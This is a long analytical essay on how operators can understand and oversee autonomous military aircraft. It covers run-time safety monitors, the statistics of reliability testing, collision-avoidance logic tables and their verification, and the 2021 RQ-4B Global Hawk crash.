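Suppose an agent flies a more agile aircraft straight at the edge of its patrol area at 400 knots (206 metres per second), and the fallback uses 60 degrees of bank. The turn radius is about 2,490 metres, so the aircraft moves that much closer to the boundary before it is flying parallel to it. If the monitor and the roll into the turn together take two seconds, the aircraft covers another 410 metres. With a safety margin of 500 metres, the monitor has to switch to the fallback 3.4 kilometres from the boundary.

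| Speed | Bank | Turn radius | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 knots | 60 degrees | 2.5 km | 3.4 km |
| 500 knots | 60 degrees | 3.9 km | 4.9 km |
| 400 knots | 45 degrees | 4.3 km | 5.2 km |

Flying 25 per cent faster increases the turn radius by 56 per cent, because the radius is proportional to the square of the speed. A 50-knot wind blowing towards the boundary would carry the first aircraft more than 500 metres further during the manoeuvre, enough to push it across despite the margin. Singletary and colleagues left wind out of the model they used to design Guardrails, so a crew relying on such a system would need to know how much wind its margins allow for.

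Guardrails does not switch abruptly from the pilot to the fallback. It blends their commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command.

λ, the fallback's share of the command, is close to 0 far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit. If λ is 0.25, the aircraft receives three-quarters of the pilot's command and a quarter of the fallback's. This blending makes the intervention smoother, but it can have side effects. When the pilot kept pushing the aircraft towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. An operator who didn't know about the blending might have mistaken the bouncing for a fault.

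### What the operator still has to learn

With a monitor like this, an agent on patrol can cut corners or reverse direction without the operator having to learn why. The operator needs to know the limits, what the fallback will do, and roughly when it will begin. Knowing when the agent will regain control also helps. Some systems return control as soon as the danger has passed, while others wait for a separate condition, such as a computer reset that a person supervises.

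Operators also have to know when the protection is unavailable. The F-16's system does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly to carry out the recovery. If an aircraft has separate monitors for the ground and for an airspace boundary, the operator should know which takes priority. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that would deal with an imminent ground collision first, even if that meant crossing the boundary.

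The case for learning these branches in advance is as strong as it is for a lost-link plan, and there are far fewer of them than there are routes an agent could take. Some of the numbers depend on the aircraft, since speed and bank determine how much room it needs to turn. Search's manual could explain the fallback for every aircraft type, but each flight manual would still have to give its own switching distances.

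Pilots will switch off a monitor that interrupts them too often. The developers of the F-16 system therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and began a recovery when they were no longer comfortable waiting. From the results, the developers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery without scraping the ground. One pilot thought a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. It helped that pilots had already learned the recovery manoeuvre, and that test pilots knew the system was 98 per cent reliable.

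### Training and trust in 2026

The Air Force is gathering experience with Collaborative Combat Aircraft while still writing the guidance. Its Experimental Operations Unit, set up in 2024, is developing a playbook of tactics. According to DVIDS, the US military's media distribution service, the unit planned to refine its ideas in simulators and then check the results in live flights.

In April 2026, members of the Experimental Operations Unit operated Anduril's YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base in California without relying on engineers or test pilots to control it. They used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the automatic taxi and take-off, and send new orders in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. The Air Force accepted some risk by giving them the aircraft so early. Colonel Timothy Helfrich,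 who oversees the purchase of fighters, argued in the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that an "85% solution" now was far better than a complete one that never arrived.

Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force under President Biden, argued for simulation and exercises in July, saying that operators have to "accumulate a basis for trust over time" (Defense News, 2026). He considers simulators with human pilots in the cockpits the best tool, because crews can fight many more battles in them than in the air. He also looked forward to seeing the aircraft at Red Flag, the Air Force's main air combat exercise, but worried that the service might use early setbacks as an excuse to retreat.

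According to Kendall, pilots with uncrewed wingmen were heavily defeating those without them in simulations, and losing no crewed fighters. That is a good reason to want the wingmen, but a pilot can win with an agent and still be bad at telling whether its unexpected behaviour is sound or faulty. To measure that skill, instructors would have to include some faulty behaviour, as in tests of displays. They should also count how often pilots stopped useful behaviour.

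Live tests have moved towards the kind of supervision Search describes. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet (Defense One, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*, 2025). Crewed fighters flew alongside both Collaborative Combat Aircraft designs in the summer of 2026, but did not control them. In early October, an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, and its software worked out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks to carry them out. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, notes that the pilot commanded only one aircraft. The test is therefore little evidence of how much attention a pilot could give to each of several.

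Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that, by November, software called Hivemind had flown several of the aircraft in formation and carried out tactics against opponents beyond visual range. Trevithick (2026) reported in September, in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, that the Air Force had chosen Exercise Emerald Flag for the wingmen's first large-scale exercise. The programme has continued despite the crash of a YFQ-42A in April.

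U.S. Air Force officials partly share Search's diagnosis. Their 2026 briefing, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, describes the aircraft as "battle managed" rather than flown, and lists restrictive guidance among the cultural obstacles. But Luke Cropsey, then a major general in charge of the service's battle network, would give agents less freedom at first. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he favoured narrow uses of AI in which people still know roughly what results to expect and can check them. Search gives intuition less weight. The two approaches could work in sequence, with operators starting on tasks they can check for themselves and moving to harder ones as the statistics accumulate.

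### How many trials a probability needs

The failures that matter most are rare, so even a long test may not produce one. If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 patrols without a failure, the rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. Guardrails passed all 14 of its flight test points. Even if those points had been a random sample of the conditions it would face, the result would have been compatible with a failure rate as high as 19 per cent.

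In commercial aviation, engineers must consider failures down to a probability of one in a billion. Demonstrating a rate that low by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. The Air Force eventually wants 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and if each flew 200 hours a year, the fleet would take 15,000 years to fly that many hours.

The Air Force can accept far more risk with an uncrewed aircraft than an airline can with passengers, at least when nobody is flying nearby. Simulators can easily run a million patrols, but a simulator can't reveal a fault it can't reproduce, however many patrols it runs. This is the main reason to combine probabilities with run-time assurance. Statistics can help an operator choose between routes, while engineers use the physics of a turn to work out whether the aircraft can still avoid a boundary.

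### When the figures go out of date

That calculation also rests on a model. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee no longer holds if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model behind it. On the X-62, the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues could fix that with a larger margin. Errors in estimating an agent's reliability in combat are harder to correct, because an enemy may jam its sensors or behave in ways the simulator's designers did not anticipate. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that an AI model's good benchmark results do not establish that the complete system will behave safely in unfamiliar conditions.

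A software update can make the reliability figures obsolete. Search writes that an agent with 10,000 years of perfect training data would still make a mistake if the latest update contained a bug. Kendall described testers who collected data from flights of an F-16 modified with AI, ran a million simulations to adjust its software overnight, and flew again the next day. The Air Force could rerun the simulations after each update and print the software version beside every figure, but it could not repeat months of live flights each time.

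The monitor is less vulnerable, since its guarantee doesn't depend on the agent. But it would need new calculations if an update changed how the aircraft turned or how quickly its controls responded.

### Harms outside the limits

A monitor prevents only the harms its designers have defined. During some of the X-62 tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly while Guardrails enforced the limits on altitude, position and g-force. No limit covered the loss of speed. The flights exposed this problem, which allowed Singletary and colleagues to suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

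Designers could add more limits, but each one reduces the agent's freedom, and two limits may require opposite manoeuvres. Some failures are also hard to express as a limit. A wingman could stay inside its airspace, avoid every other aircraft and still leave the fighter it was supposed to protect exposed to attack. The operator would have to recognise the bad decision without an alarm.

The fallback can also be dangerous, because a faulty sensor could make a run-time monitor intervene when nothing is wrong, as a faulty sensor did with MCAS. The F-16's designers tried to prevent this by making the system check for failures in the equipment it depends on and letting the pilot interrupt a recovery. The operator of an uncrewed aircraft can interrupt a recovery only if the link is working and there is time to use it.

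### Responsibility for an act no page described

Search proposes that the manual define what operators are responsible for as conditions change, because otherwise they will have no reason to take responsibility for an agent's actions. Those responsibilities are difficult to define if, as Devitt argues, responsibility depends on what a person could reasonably foresee. An operator who reads that three patrols in 100 go wrong can foresee that a patrol may go wrong, but not that the aircraft will turn into the path of a tanker.

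The operator can still answer for the decision to accept the risk. An operator who sends an agent into an irregular area near other aircraft, despite a printed warning that 30 per cent of its unexpected turns there are faulty, has made a choice that others can judge. But if the manual gave the rate as 5 per cent and the true figure was 30, much of the responsibility belongs to the people who ran the simulations and approved the number.

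The Air Force would therefore need to know who those people are. Search calls for updates to reach many fleets quickly, and each update would need an approver who is as easy to identify as a flight manual's manager. The Air Force should also record the software version, the limits in force and the stated probability when an operator hands over a task. Investigators could then tell whether the operator took an unreasonable risk or relied on a wrong figure.

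## Can every branch be written down?

Whether an operator took an unreasonable risk depends partly on what the operator could have read beforehand. People often say that no manual could contain all of an automated aircraft's logic, which can mean three things. The branches may be impossible to list, because there are too many or because the aircraft works them out only in flight. Engineers may be able to list them but not keep the list current as the software and the mission change. Or the list may be complete and current but too long for an operator to learn before a flight or search during one.

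These limits on listing branches, keeping them current and learning them have different remedies. Issuing corrections faster helps keep the branches current, for example, but doesn't help a crew that can't find the right page.

### How fast combinations multiply

Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the link is working and whether the fuel is above a certain level, can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Twenty conditions can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. A pilot reviewing each of those for one minute, without a break, would need almost two years.

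Combinations of faults grow more slowly, because only a few faults are likely to occur at once. If an aircraft has 200 possible faults, a manual can have an entry for each. But there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 possible pairs, and 200 × 199 × 198 / 6 = 1,313,400 groups of three. This helps explain why flight manuals leave multiple emergencies to the crew's judgement.

The order of events can matter too, as it did on the MD-88 that climbed through its assigned altitude. A list of twenty events gives 1,140 combinations of three, but 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 sequences if order matters.

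Even these figures are too low for a real aircraft. Fuel, wind and distance can each take many values, and some branches depend on timing, such as the one a 737 pilot encounters when turning the altitude knob at one click per second.

### Why a tree can be much shorter than a table

A manual does not need a separate entry for every combination of conditions, because many combinations call for the same action. Suppose a lost-link plan depends on four conditions: whether the link is working, whether the aircraft has more fuel than it needs to get home with a reserve, whether any waiting time is left, and whether the holding area is clear of storms. A table of every combination would have 16 rows, but the plan can be written in five lines.

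| Link working? | Spare fuel? | Waiting time left? | Holding area clear? | Action | Rows replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Either | Obey the pilot | 8 |
| No | No | Either | Either | Return to base | 4 |
| No | Yes | No | Either | Return to base | 2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Return to base | 1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hold | 1 |

Drawn as a tree, this takes four questions. If every further condition worked the same way, with one answer settling the matter and the other leading to the next question, twenty conditions would need only twenty questions. Heymann and Degani's method shortens manuals in a similar way, by merging states that the operator does not need to tell apart.

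The order of the questions affects the length of the tree. If it began with the holding area, then the waiting time, then the fuel, it would need the link question in four places, for a total of seven questions. In three of those places, the aircraft obeys the pilot if the link is working and returns to base if it isn't. A diagram can combine those three into one question with three paths leading to it, which reduces the total to five.

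Some logic, when written as a tree, needs a separate ending for every combination of inputs. A hallway light with a switch at each end changes whenever anyone flips either switch, so nobody can predict its state without knowing the position of both. With twenty such switches, the tree would need 1,048,576 endings. Engineers rarely design an aircraft this way on purpose, but every mode that reverses the effect of another control makes the logic more like this.

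A short tree may also be short because somebody forgot a question, as with the three-hour hold.

### Procedures keyed to symptoms

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, nuclear power plants greatly reduced the number of branches their emergency procedures needed. In the accident, a relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping, but the operators concluded from their instruments that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Procedures at the time generally required operators to diagnose the accident before they could find the right instructions, and a combination of faults might match none of the accidents listed.

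American plants then adopted procedures based on symptoms. Operators check key functions, such as whether the reactor has shut down, whether water is cooling the core, and whether heat has somewhere to go. If a function is failing, they restore it by whatever means they have and can look for the cause later. Suppose 200 faults can each threaten one or more of six functions. There are 1.3 million possible combinations of three faults, but operators still have only six functions to check, in order of importance.

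The fuel check that Cantwell's aircraft lacked is a rule of this kind, because it would send the aircraft home when fuel ran low, whether the cause was a leak, a headwind or a badly chosen waiting time. Run-time assurance relies on the same idea.

But different causes may need different actions even when their symptoms look alike, as those of MCAS and other kinds of unwanted trim did on the 737 MAX. A faulty sensor can also indicate a problem that doesn't exist. Symptom-based procedures greatly reduce the number of branches an operator needs if their writers choose the right symptoms and the instruments report those symptoms correctly.

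### What contingency routes cost to plan

A fuel rule can determine when an aircraft turns back, but someone still has to plan a safe route. For a crewed flight of a few hours, that mostly means choosing an alternate airport and carrying enough fuel to reach it. NASA's *Mission Planning Requirements Document* (2005), a draft for uncrewed aircraft that fly above 43,000 feet for a day or longer, called for much more, including routes to follow if the link was lost or the control station failed. Planners would also choose where to end a flight in an emergency, with the intended airfield as the first choice, followed by another airfield for uncrewed aircraft, an ordinary airfield, and finally an uninhabited area. The mission plan was to include as many of these routes as possible.

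NASA's draft says only that the right response to multiple failures depends on which failures occur. It does not try to get around the limit on how many branches can be listed. Its lost-link instructions also show how easily a branch can be left out. They tell the aircraft to fly to a holding area near its landing airport and stay there until communications return, but that passage does not say what to do when fuel runs low.

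Keeping the plans current was just as difficult, because a flight could outlast every available weather forecast and its routes would need revising along the way. But at the time, operators who wanted to fly outside restricted and warning areas had to submit their routes and lost-link procedures in an application at least 60 days ahead.

For the Global Hawk's early flights, this planning took "weeks or months" for a single mission, according to *Innovative Development*, a RAND Corporation study of the test programme. The aircraft's planning software had to work with the Air Force's, which was not designed for long flights with hundreds of waypoints, and the test staff were often preparing five or more missions at once.

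Some invented figures suggest why it took so long. If a mission has 300 waypoints, and planners prepare routes from each one for four kinds of failure and two possible airfields, they need 300 × 4 × 2 = 2,400 routes. If each route takes ten minutes to check, one person would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Planners can save much of this work by using one route home for a whole stretch of the flight, but they must then check that it works from everywhere along that stretch.

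In December 1999, a Global Hawk returned early because of a temperature problem in its avionics bay, and congestion at Edwards Air Force Base forced it to use a secondary contingency plan. It landed normally, but nobody had validated that plan's taxi commands, which were to accelerate and turn right, as the aircraft would after take-off. It followed them exactly and ended up in the desert with its nose buried in the sand. This branch was written down, but an overworked planning team had failed to notice that it was wrong. The squadron that helped with the planning said afterwards that it had expected such a breakdown.

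### Routes and goals chosen in flight

Engineers had designed the Global Hawk to carry out its plan without help, and one operator said people expected to use it like a "wind-up toy". According to *Innovative Development*, the test squadron learned to "trick" the aircraft into photographing targets that weren't in its mission plan. The operators could do this only because they understood the aircraft's logic well.

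In 2021, the US Air Force gave Northrop Grumman, the aircraft's manufacturer, a contract for a more official solution. SpaceWar's *Northrop Grumman awarded Mission Planning Contract to increase Global Hawk flexibility* (2021) describes a software update called Dynamic Mission Operations, which would let operators reroute the aircraft during flight as conditions changed. The upgrade was then on track to enter service in 2023.

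If an aircraft can be rerouted in flight, no document printed before take-off can show where it will go. The operator who orders the new route knows it, but the contingency routes attached to the old one pose a greater risk. A path home that avoids the mountains from one track may run into them from another, so the software or the operator has to replace the contingency routes in flight, at the same time as the main route.

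Operators cannot in practice list every branch when the aircraft's own computer chooses among goals. Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026) report in *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* that most uncrewed aircraft still use contingency procedures that people define in advance. These procedures react to a failure, for example by sending the aircraft home, even if it could still complete part of its mission. The researchers want the aircraft to generate several plans, compare them by how much of the mission each would achieve and how likely the aircraft would be to survive, and carry out the best one. They had not yet built the complete system or tested it in flight.

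If an aircraft delivering aid after a disaster has five drop sites and can skip any or all of them, it can choose which to visit, and in what order, in 326 ways. With ten sites there are 9,864,101 ways, not counting the different routes between sites.

An operator could still learn how the computer ranks its plans. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that if two plans achieve every goal, the aircraft should choose the one that keeps more landing sites within reach. A manual could state that rule in a sentence. But to predict which plan the aircraft will choose, the operator would need to know which sites it counts as reachable, and after an earthquake the aircraft may have more recent information than the people on the ground.

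Nagarajan and colleagues point out that even if an operator can predict a lost-link manoeuvre perfectly, it may surprise everyone else in the airspace, because they don't know that the link has failed.

### Collision avoidance by written rules

Collision-avoidance systems are a good test of all three limits because engineers have used written rules, a calculated table and a neural network to do much the same job. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which large airliners around the world must carry, uses written rules. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS II instructs the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

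Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe its basic method, which is easy to follow:

1. Extend both aircraft's current paths in straight lines, and estimate how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will be.
2. If both figures are small, model a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond.
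3. Choose the direction that gives more separation, and then the lowest vertical rate that gives enough.

The exceptions are much harder to follow. Engineers added rules to compensate for sensor errors and for differences in how pilots respond. Other rules determine when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an instruction, and how to handle several aircraft at once. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had instructed the first to climb and the second to descend, but the first pilot followed a controller's order to descend while the second obeyed TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected the problem and reversed its instruction to the second aircraft. Engineers later wrote a modification for that situation.

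Version 7, a major revision of the TCAS II logic, contained more than 300 separately defined changes, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7 Volume I* (1999). The laboratory's *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) describes rules of thumb in the logic "whose justification has been lost". Michael Castle, an engineer advising the FAA, said that only "a small set of people really understand" the written logic, and that the industry had to rely on them for every improvement (reported in Rosenkrans, *ACAS X*, 2014).

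People were therefore able to write down TCAS II's rules, but even engineers struggle to learn them, which makes upkeep slow. Pilots cope because they only need to follow the system's instructions.

### A table that no one wrote

For the successor, ACAS X, engineers describe the problem and a computer works out the answers. The engineers supply a model of how aircraft and pilots tend to behave, and a penalty for each bad outcome. In Castle's example, an alert counts as one hundredth as bad as a near mid-air collision. The computer divides the possible situations into a grid and works backwards from the moment of a potential collision. For each situation one step earlier, it averages the penalties that might follow each action, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the action with the lowest total. It repeats this for each earlier step until the table is full.

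Working backwards means the computer doesn't have to check every possible sequence of actions. A system that chooses one of three actions every second for 40 seconds has 3⁴⁰ possible sequences, about 12 billion billion. But if there are 1,000 possible situations at each second, the computer has to evaluate only 40 × 1,000 × 3 = 120,000 choices. The real problem is far bigger, with up to ten million situations. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that solving it took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

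In flight, the system looks up its situation every second and picks the action with the lowest cost. In another of Castle's examples, doing nothing had a cost of 0.8 and levelling off a cost of 0.1, so the system issued the pilot an instruction to level off.

The table contained branches its designers had not expected. When two aircraft were at nearly the same altitude, the best choice was sometimes to delay the alert until it was clearer which would end up higher. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. In simulations, ACAS X reduced the risk of collision by 47 per cent compared with TCAS and gave 40 per cent fewer alerts. But it gave 38 per cent more alerts during approaches to parallel runways, a situation its designers had not explicitly included in the model.

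Engineers can update ACAS X by uploading a new table, without rewriting any code. This makes the system easier to maintain, but a manual describing the table would be hard to keep current, because a small change to one cost could alter decisions throughout the table. It would be better for a manual to describe the costs. They take up very little space and show what the system is designed to achieve, although no pilot could use them to work out the next instruction.

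### Fitting the table into a drone

The version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also order turns. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, worked with five of its tables, one for each instruction the system might have given last. Each table covers 10 values for the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, 41 distances, 39 values for each of two angles, and 12 for each aircraft's speed:

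10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 situations.

Printed at 100 situations to a page, one table would run to almost 900,000 pages. It lists every branch, but nobody could learn it or find anything in it. Even in electronic form, it is too large for many aircraft computers, so engineers have tried several ways to shrink it.

| Form of the logic | Storage | Decisions that match the table |
|---|---|---|
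| Earlier table, used by Julian and colleagues | Over 2 GB | All |
| Decision trees fitted to that table | Up to 100 MB | Less than 94% |
| One large neural network trained on it | 2.4 MB | 98% |
| Tables used by Boniol and colleagues | 944 MB each | All |
| Exact diagrams of those tables | 1.8 to 2.8 MB each | All |

The trees and the network come from *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). Their single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer, so they replaced it with 45 smaller ones, each for a different part of the problem. In ten million simulated encounters, the final set of networks had slightly fewer near collisions than the table, 1.451 per 10,000 encounters against 1.472, but reversed its instructions somewhat more often. A network can do better than the table it imitates because the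 table uses the values stored for the nearest grid point, while the network's output varies smoothly between points.

A high overall match can hide poor agreement in the situations that matter most, because in most situations the right instruction is to do nothing. Boniol and colleagues tested five of the 45 networks that researchers commonly use. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of situations that needed no turn, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those that needed one. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 per cent for turns with a single large network. The two groups used different networks and tables of different sizes, so some of the gap may come from a mismatch between versions. The simulations also show that a different turn isn't necessarily dangerous. But an operator who had learned the table would often predict the network's turns wrongly.

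Boniol and colleagues avoided the approximation by turning each table into a binary decision diagram, a tree that shows identical parts only once, like the repeated link question in the lost-link plan. They wrote each situation as 30 yes-or-no digits. For the largest kind of table, reordering the questions cut their number from 902,180 to 483,638. They then checked the finished program against every entry in the tables. The diagrams contain the chosen instruction but not the scores behind it, which the system needs when it has to avoid several aircraft at once.

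To check whether a particular instruction applies, a computer has to answer no more than 30 of those questions. A person could slowly do the same but wouldn't learn much from it, because a typical question is whether one digit in the code for a distance is a 1. The complete set of diagrams is a kind of exact decision tree. It takes about 1.5 million lines of computer code, which is small enough for a drone, but people couldn't use it as a manual.

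### Proving a statement about every branch

An operator may not need to know every branch if engineers can prove a statement about all of them. Formal verification does this by searching for an exception, much as Rushby's program searched for events that would prove a pilot's expectation wrong. Engineers describe the situations the statement covers and the behaviour that would make it false. The program then looks for a covered situation in which the aircraft's logic produces that behaviour. If there is one, the program reports it as a counterexample, and if there is none, the statement is true of every branch.

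If the program were given the statement "the aircraft never keeps holding when it has only enough fuel to get home", it would quickly find a counterexample for Cantwell's aircraft, in which the fuel reaches the minimum with two hours of the wait remaining. Planners would not have to list the other situations, but they would still have to think of the statement, and a planner who had thought of it might have added the fuel question in the first place.

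Boniol and colleagues proved that if another aircraft approaches almost directly from behind, no faster than one's own and within a certain range of distances, the tables never call for a turn. A pilot can remember that statement, and it covers a great many entries. They also checked ten statements that other researchers had proposed and had verified on a few of the neural networks. Four of the ten were false for at least one of the original tables, and the counterexamples were real entries. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables contain mistakes or the statements don't describe what a good system should do.

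Engineers can also verify a neural network, although it has no written branches. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 internal units each, according to *MUC-G4* (2025). Each unit either passes a signal on or blocks it, which in principle allows 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. The Reluplex method doesn't have to try these patterns one by one, because it treats the network as a system of equations and looks for any input that would lead to a forbidden output. According to Julian and colleagues, it could show, for instance, that a network always gives an alert when another aircraft is nearby.

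Verification avoids the need to list every branch, and it leaves operators less to learn because a few proven statements can stand in for millions of entries. Upkeep is also easier, since a computer can repeat the proof after each update. The proof covers only the logic, though. It can show that the system will call for a left turn, but not that the sensors have located the other aircraft correctly or that the turn will be enough to avoid it.

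### Extracting a tree from a learned policy

Proven statements cover what a system will always or never do. An operator who wants to know what it will usually do might prefer a decision tree, which engineers can produce even for a policy that has no rules inside it. They run the policy in a simulator and record each situation with the policy's action. A program then finds the yes-or-no question that best separates the situations by action, such as whether the other aircraft is closer than two miles. It repeats this within each of the two resulting groups until the tree reaches a chosen depth. Engineers then test the tree on new situations. The share in which it picks the same action as the policy is called the tree's fidelity.

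Letting the tree fly the simulated aircraft for a while also helps. Its mistakes will lead to situations that the original policy would have avoided, and engineers can add the policy's choices in those situations to the training data.

The more faithfully a decision tree reproduces a policy, the longer it tends to be. A tree five questions deep has at most 31 questions and would fit on a page, but one 20 deep can have more than a million. Julian and colleagues built their trees from the ACAS Xu table, which already lists every decision, so they had better data than anyone could record from a policy in a simulator. Even so, trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different action from the table in more than 6 per cent of situations. A tree short enough for a manual would presumably have done worse. Trees may match simpler policies more closely, especially where large regions call for the same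 action and have simple boundaries.

Operators would also need to know where the tree's errors are. If 90 per cent of situations call for no action, a tree that always recommends doing nothing has a fidelity of 90 per cent. Engineers should therefore report fidelity separately for situations in which the aircraft acts, and print it next to the tree. They would have to extract a new tree whenever further training changed the policy.

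The table that Julian and colleagues used covered 120 million situations, so a 6 per cent error rate means more than seven million wrong predictions. An operator reading the tree could not tell which predictions were wrong.

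## What accidents show about unknown and unwritten branches

On 6 August 2021, a US Air Force pilot and an instructor were controlling an RQ-4B Global Hawk as it approached Grand Forks Air Force Base, North Dakota, for the second time that morning. Neither knew that the aircraft would now try to land unless they gave it a new route, or that it was far too high to land. It flew over the base and crashed in a farm field. Nobody was hurt, but the crash destroyed the aircraft, which was valued at about $64 million. Investigators found a branch that the crew did not know about and a hazard that no written procedure covered.

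### From the lockup to the crash

Two crews share a Global Hawk flight. One, at the mission control element, flies the mission, and the other, at the launch and recovery element, handles take-off and landing. An accident investigation board reconstructed the flight, and Air Combat Command published a summary, *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* (2022). The main events were as follows:

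1. At about 06:16, the mission control workstation locked up.
2. The aircraft headed back to base on a preprogrammed route.
3. The mission control pilot should have cut the ground station's control link promptly, which would have let the aircraft descend and land by itself. The pilot left it connected, and the aircraft reached the initial approach fix without having descended as planned.
4. The aircraft therefore began its missed approach, a programmed route that takes it around for another attempt. It descended along this route. As it passed the final approach fix, where the last descent to the runway begins, the pilot cut the link.
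5. A second pilot, working with an instructor at the launch and recovery element, connected to the aircraft but was slow to configure the workstation.
6. This pilot commanded an altitude override instead of a new route. The aircraft stayed on its programmed track and arrived at the final approach fix about 4,000 feet too high.
7. The aircraft tried to land, could not descend fast enough, and hit the ground 6.8 miles north of the runway.

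The aircraft crashed at 07:27, 71 minutes after the workstation locked up, according to the abridged board report in CHIRP's *USAF RQ-4B Accident Report*. At the time of the lockup, it was at 54,000 feet, 19,000 feet above its planned altitude, because of an earlier override command. These details from the board appear in a FlightGlobal article that daftandbarmy reposted on a Canadian military forum as *USAF pins RQ-4B loss on crew error, control logic ignorance*.

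Losing an extra 4,000 feet on an approach would take a Global Hawk two and a half minutes at 1,600 feet per minute, the fastest descent Molinari gives for the aircraft under override control. At an assumed 130 knots, it would travel about six miles in that time, and it would still have to make its normal descent to the runway.

### The aircraft would go around only once

The aircraft had already flown one missed approach because it was too high, but the manufacturer had not programmed another to follow it. Once the aircraft crossed the final approach fix a second time, it was committed to landing unless somebody commanded a new route. The same height error could therefore lead to a missed approach the first time and a landing attempt the second. Anyone who had seen the first missed approach could reasonably have expected another.

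The pilot and instructor did not know what the aircraft would do next or how high it was. Knowing the height alone might not have saved the aircraft, because they could have waited for an automatic go-around that was no longer available. Knowing the aircraft's logic would probably have been enough, because their orders were to salvage the flight and continue the mission. If they had known that the aircraft would land unless they commanded a new route, they would have had good reason to command one, even if they never noticed the height.

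This is strong evidence for teaching operators at least some branches in advance. It is weaker evidence for longer manuals, because the manufacturer must have known about the branch, and Air Combat Command did not state in its summary whether the flight manual described it. If the manual did, either the Air Force had failed to teach the branch or the crew had forgotten it. In either case, a display could have helped by showing the crew the information they lacked: "Landing on this approach. No go-around available. 4,000 feet high."

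### Too many status requests

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*, the mission control pilot requested several detailed status reports within one minute. The workstation's log places the lockup that began the sequence at that same time. The board did not establish that the requests caused the lockup, but it found that the Air Force had no documented procedure about making many such requests in quick succession.

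Knowing the manual better would not have helped the pilot, because it could not have included a warning about this. If the requests did cause the lockup, one sentence telling pilots to wait for each report before requesting the next might have prevented the accident, but somebody would have had to discover the problem first. The problem lay in the ground station's software, so even a complete account of the aircraft's own branches would not have covered it. Engineers could also make the workstation queue or refuse the requests, which would protect a pilot who forgot the rule. That protection matters because pilots are most likely to request several reports at once when they are already worried about something.

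The Air Force's written procedure required the mission control pilot to cut the link after the lockup, but the pilot did so too late. The crash involved both a missing procedure and a delay in following an existing one.

### Crew error or control logic

The board named two causes, both involving the second crew. The pilot selected the wrong commands, and the instructor did not give the pilot enough help to prevent the crash. The board also found two significant contributing factors: the mission control pilot's failure to follow procedures, and the lockup, including the lack of a documented procedure for status requests.

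The board included ignorance of the missed-approach logic in its account of events but did not list it as a separate cause. It also identified four human factors from a standard military list: not following a procedure correctly, rushing or delaying a necessary action, choosing the wrong action, and pressing on beyond reasonable limits. None of the four is specifically about lack of knowledge. The closest is choosing the wrong action, which includes wrong choices that result from "faulty logic or erroneous expectations".

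CHIRP, a British charity that runs a confidential safety reporting programme, puts more weight on the aircraft's logic. It believes the pilots did not understand how the aircraft's program worked, quickly fell behind it, and never caught up. CHIRP concludes that civilian crews flying drones beyond their line of sight will need very thorough training in the order in which an aircraft carries out its logic. It also suggests that a pilot on board would have been less likely to remain unaware of the height.

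The board's findings are compatible with CHIRP's reading, since a mistaken belief about the program may lead a pilot to choose the wrong command. But CHIRP's explanation is more useful for preventing another accident, because telling pilots to select the right command does little good if they don't know why an altitude override is the wrong one.

Engineers could also change the aircraft to let it go around again when it is too high, provided it has enough fuel. A limit on attempts is sensible, because an aircraft that kept going around without a link could run out of fuel. But one with spare fuel and a working link could at least warn its crew before its last attempt.

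### A link lost during take-off

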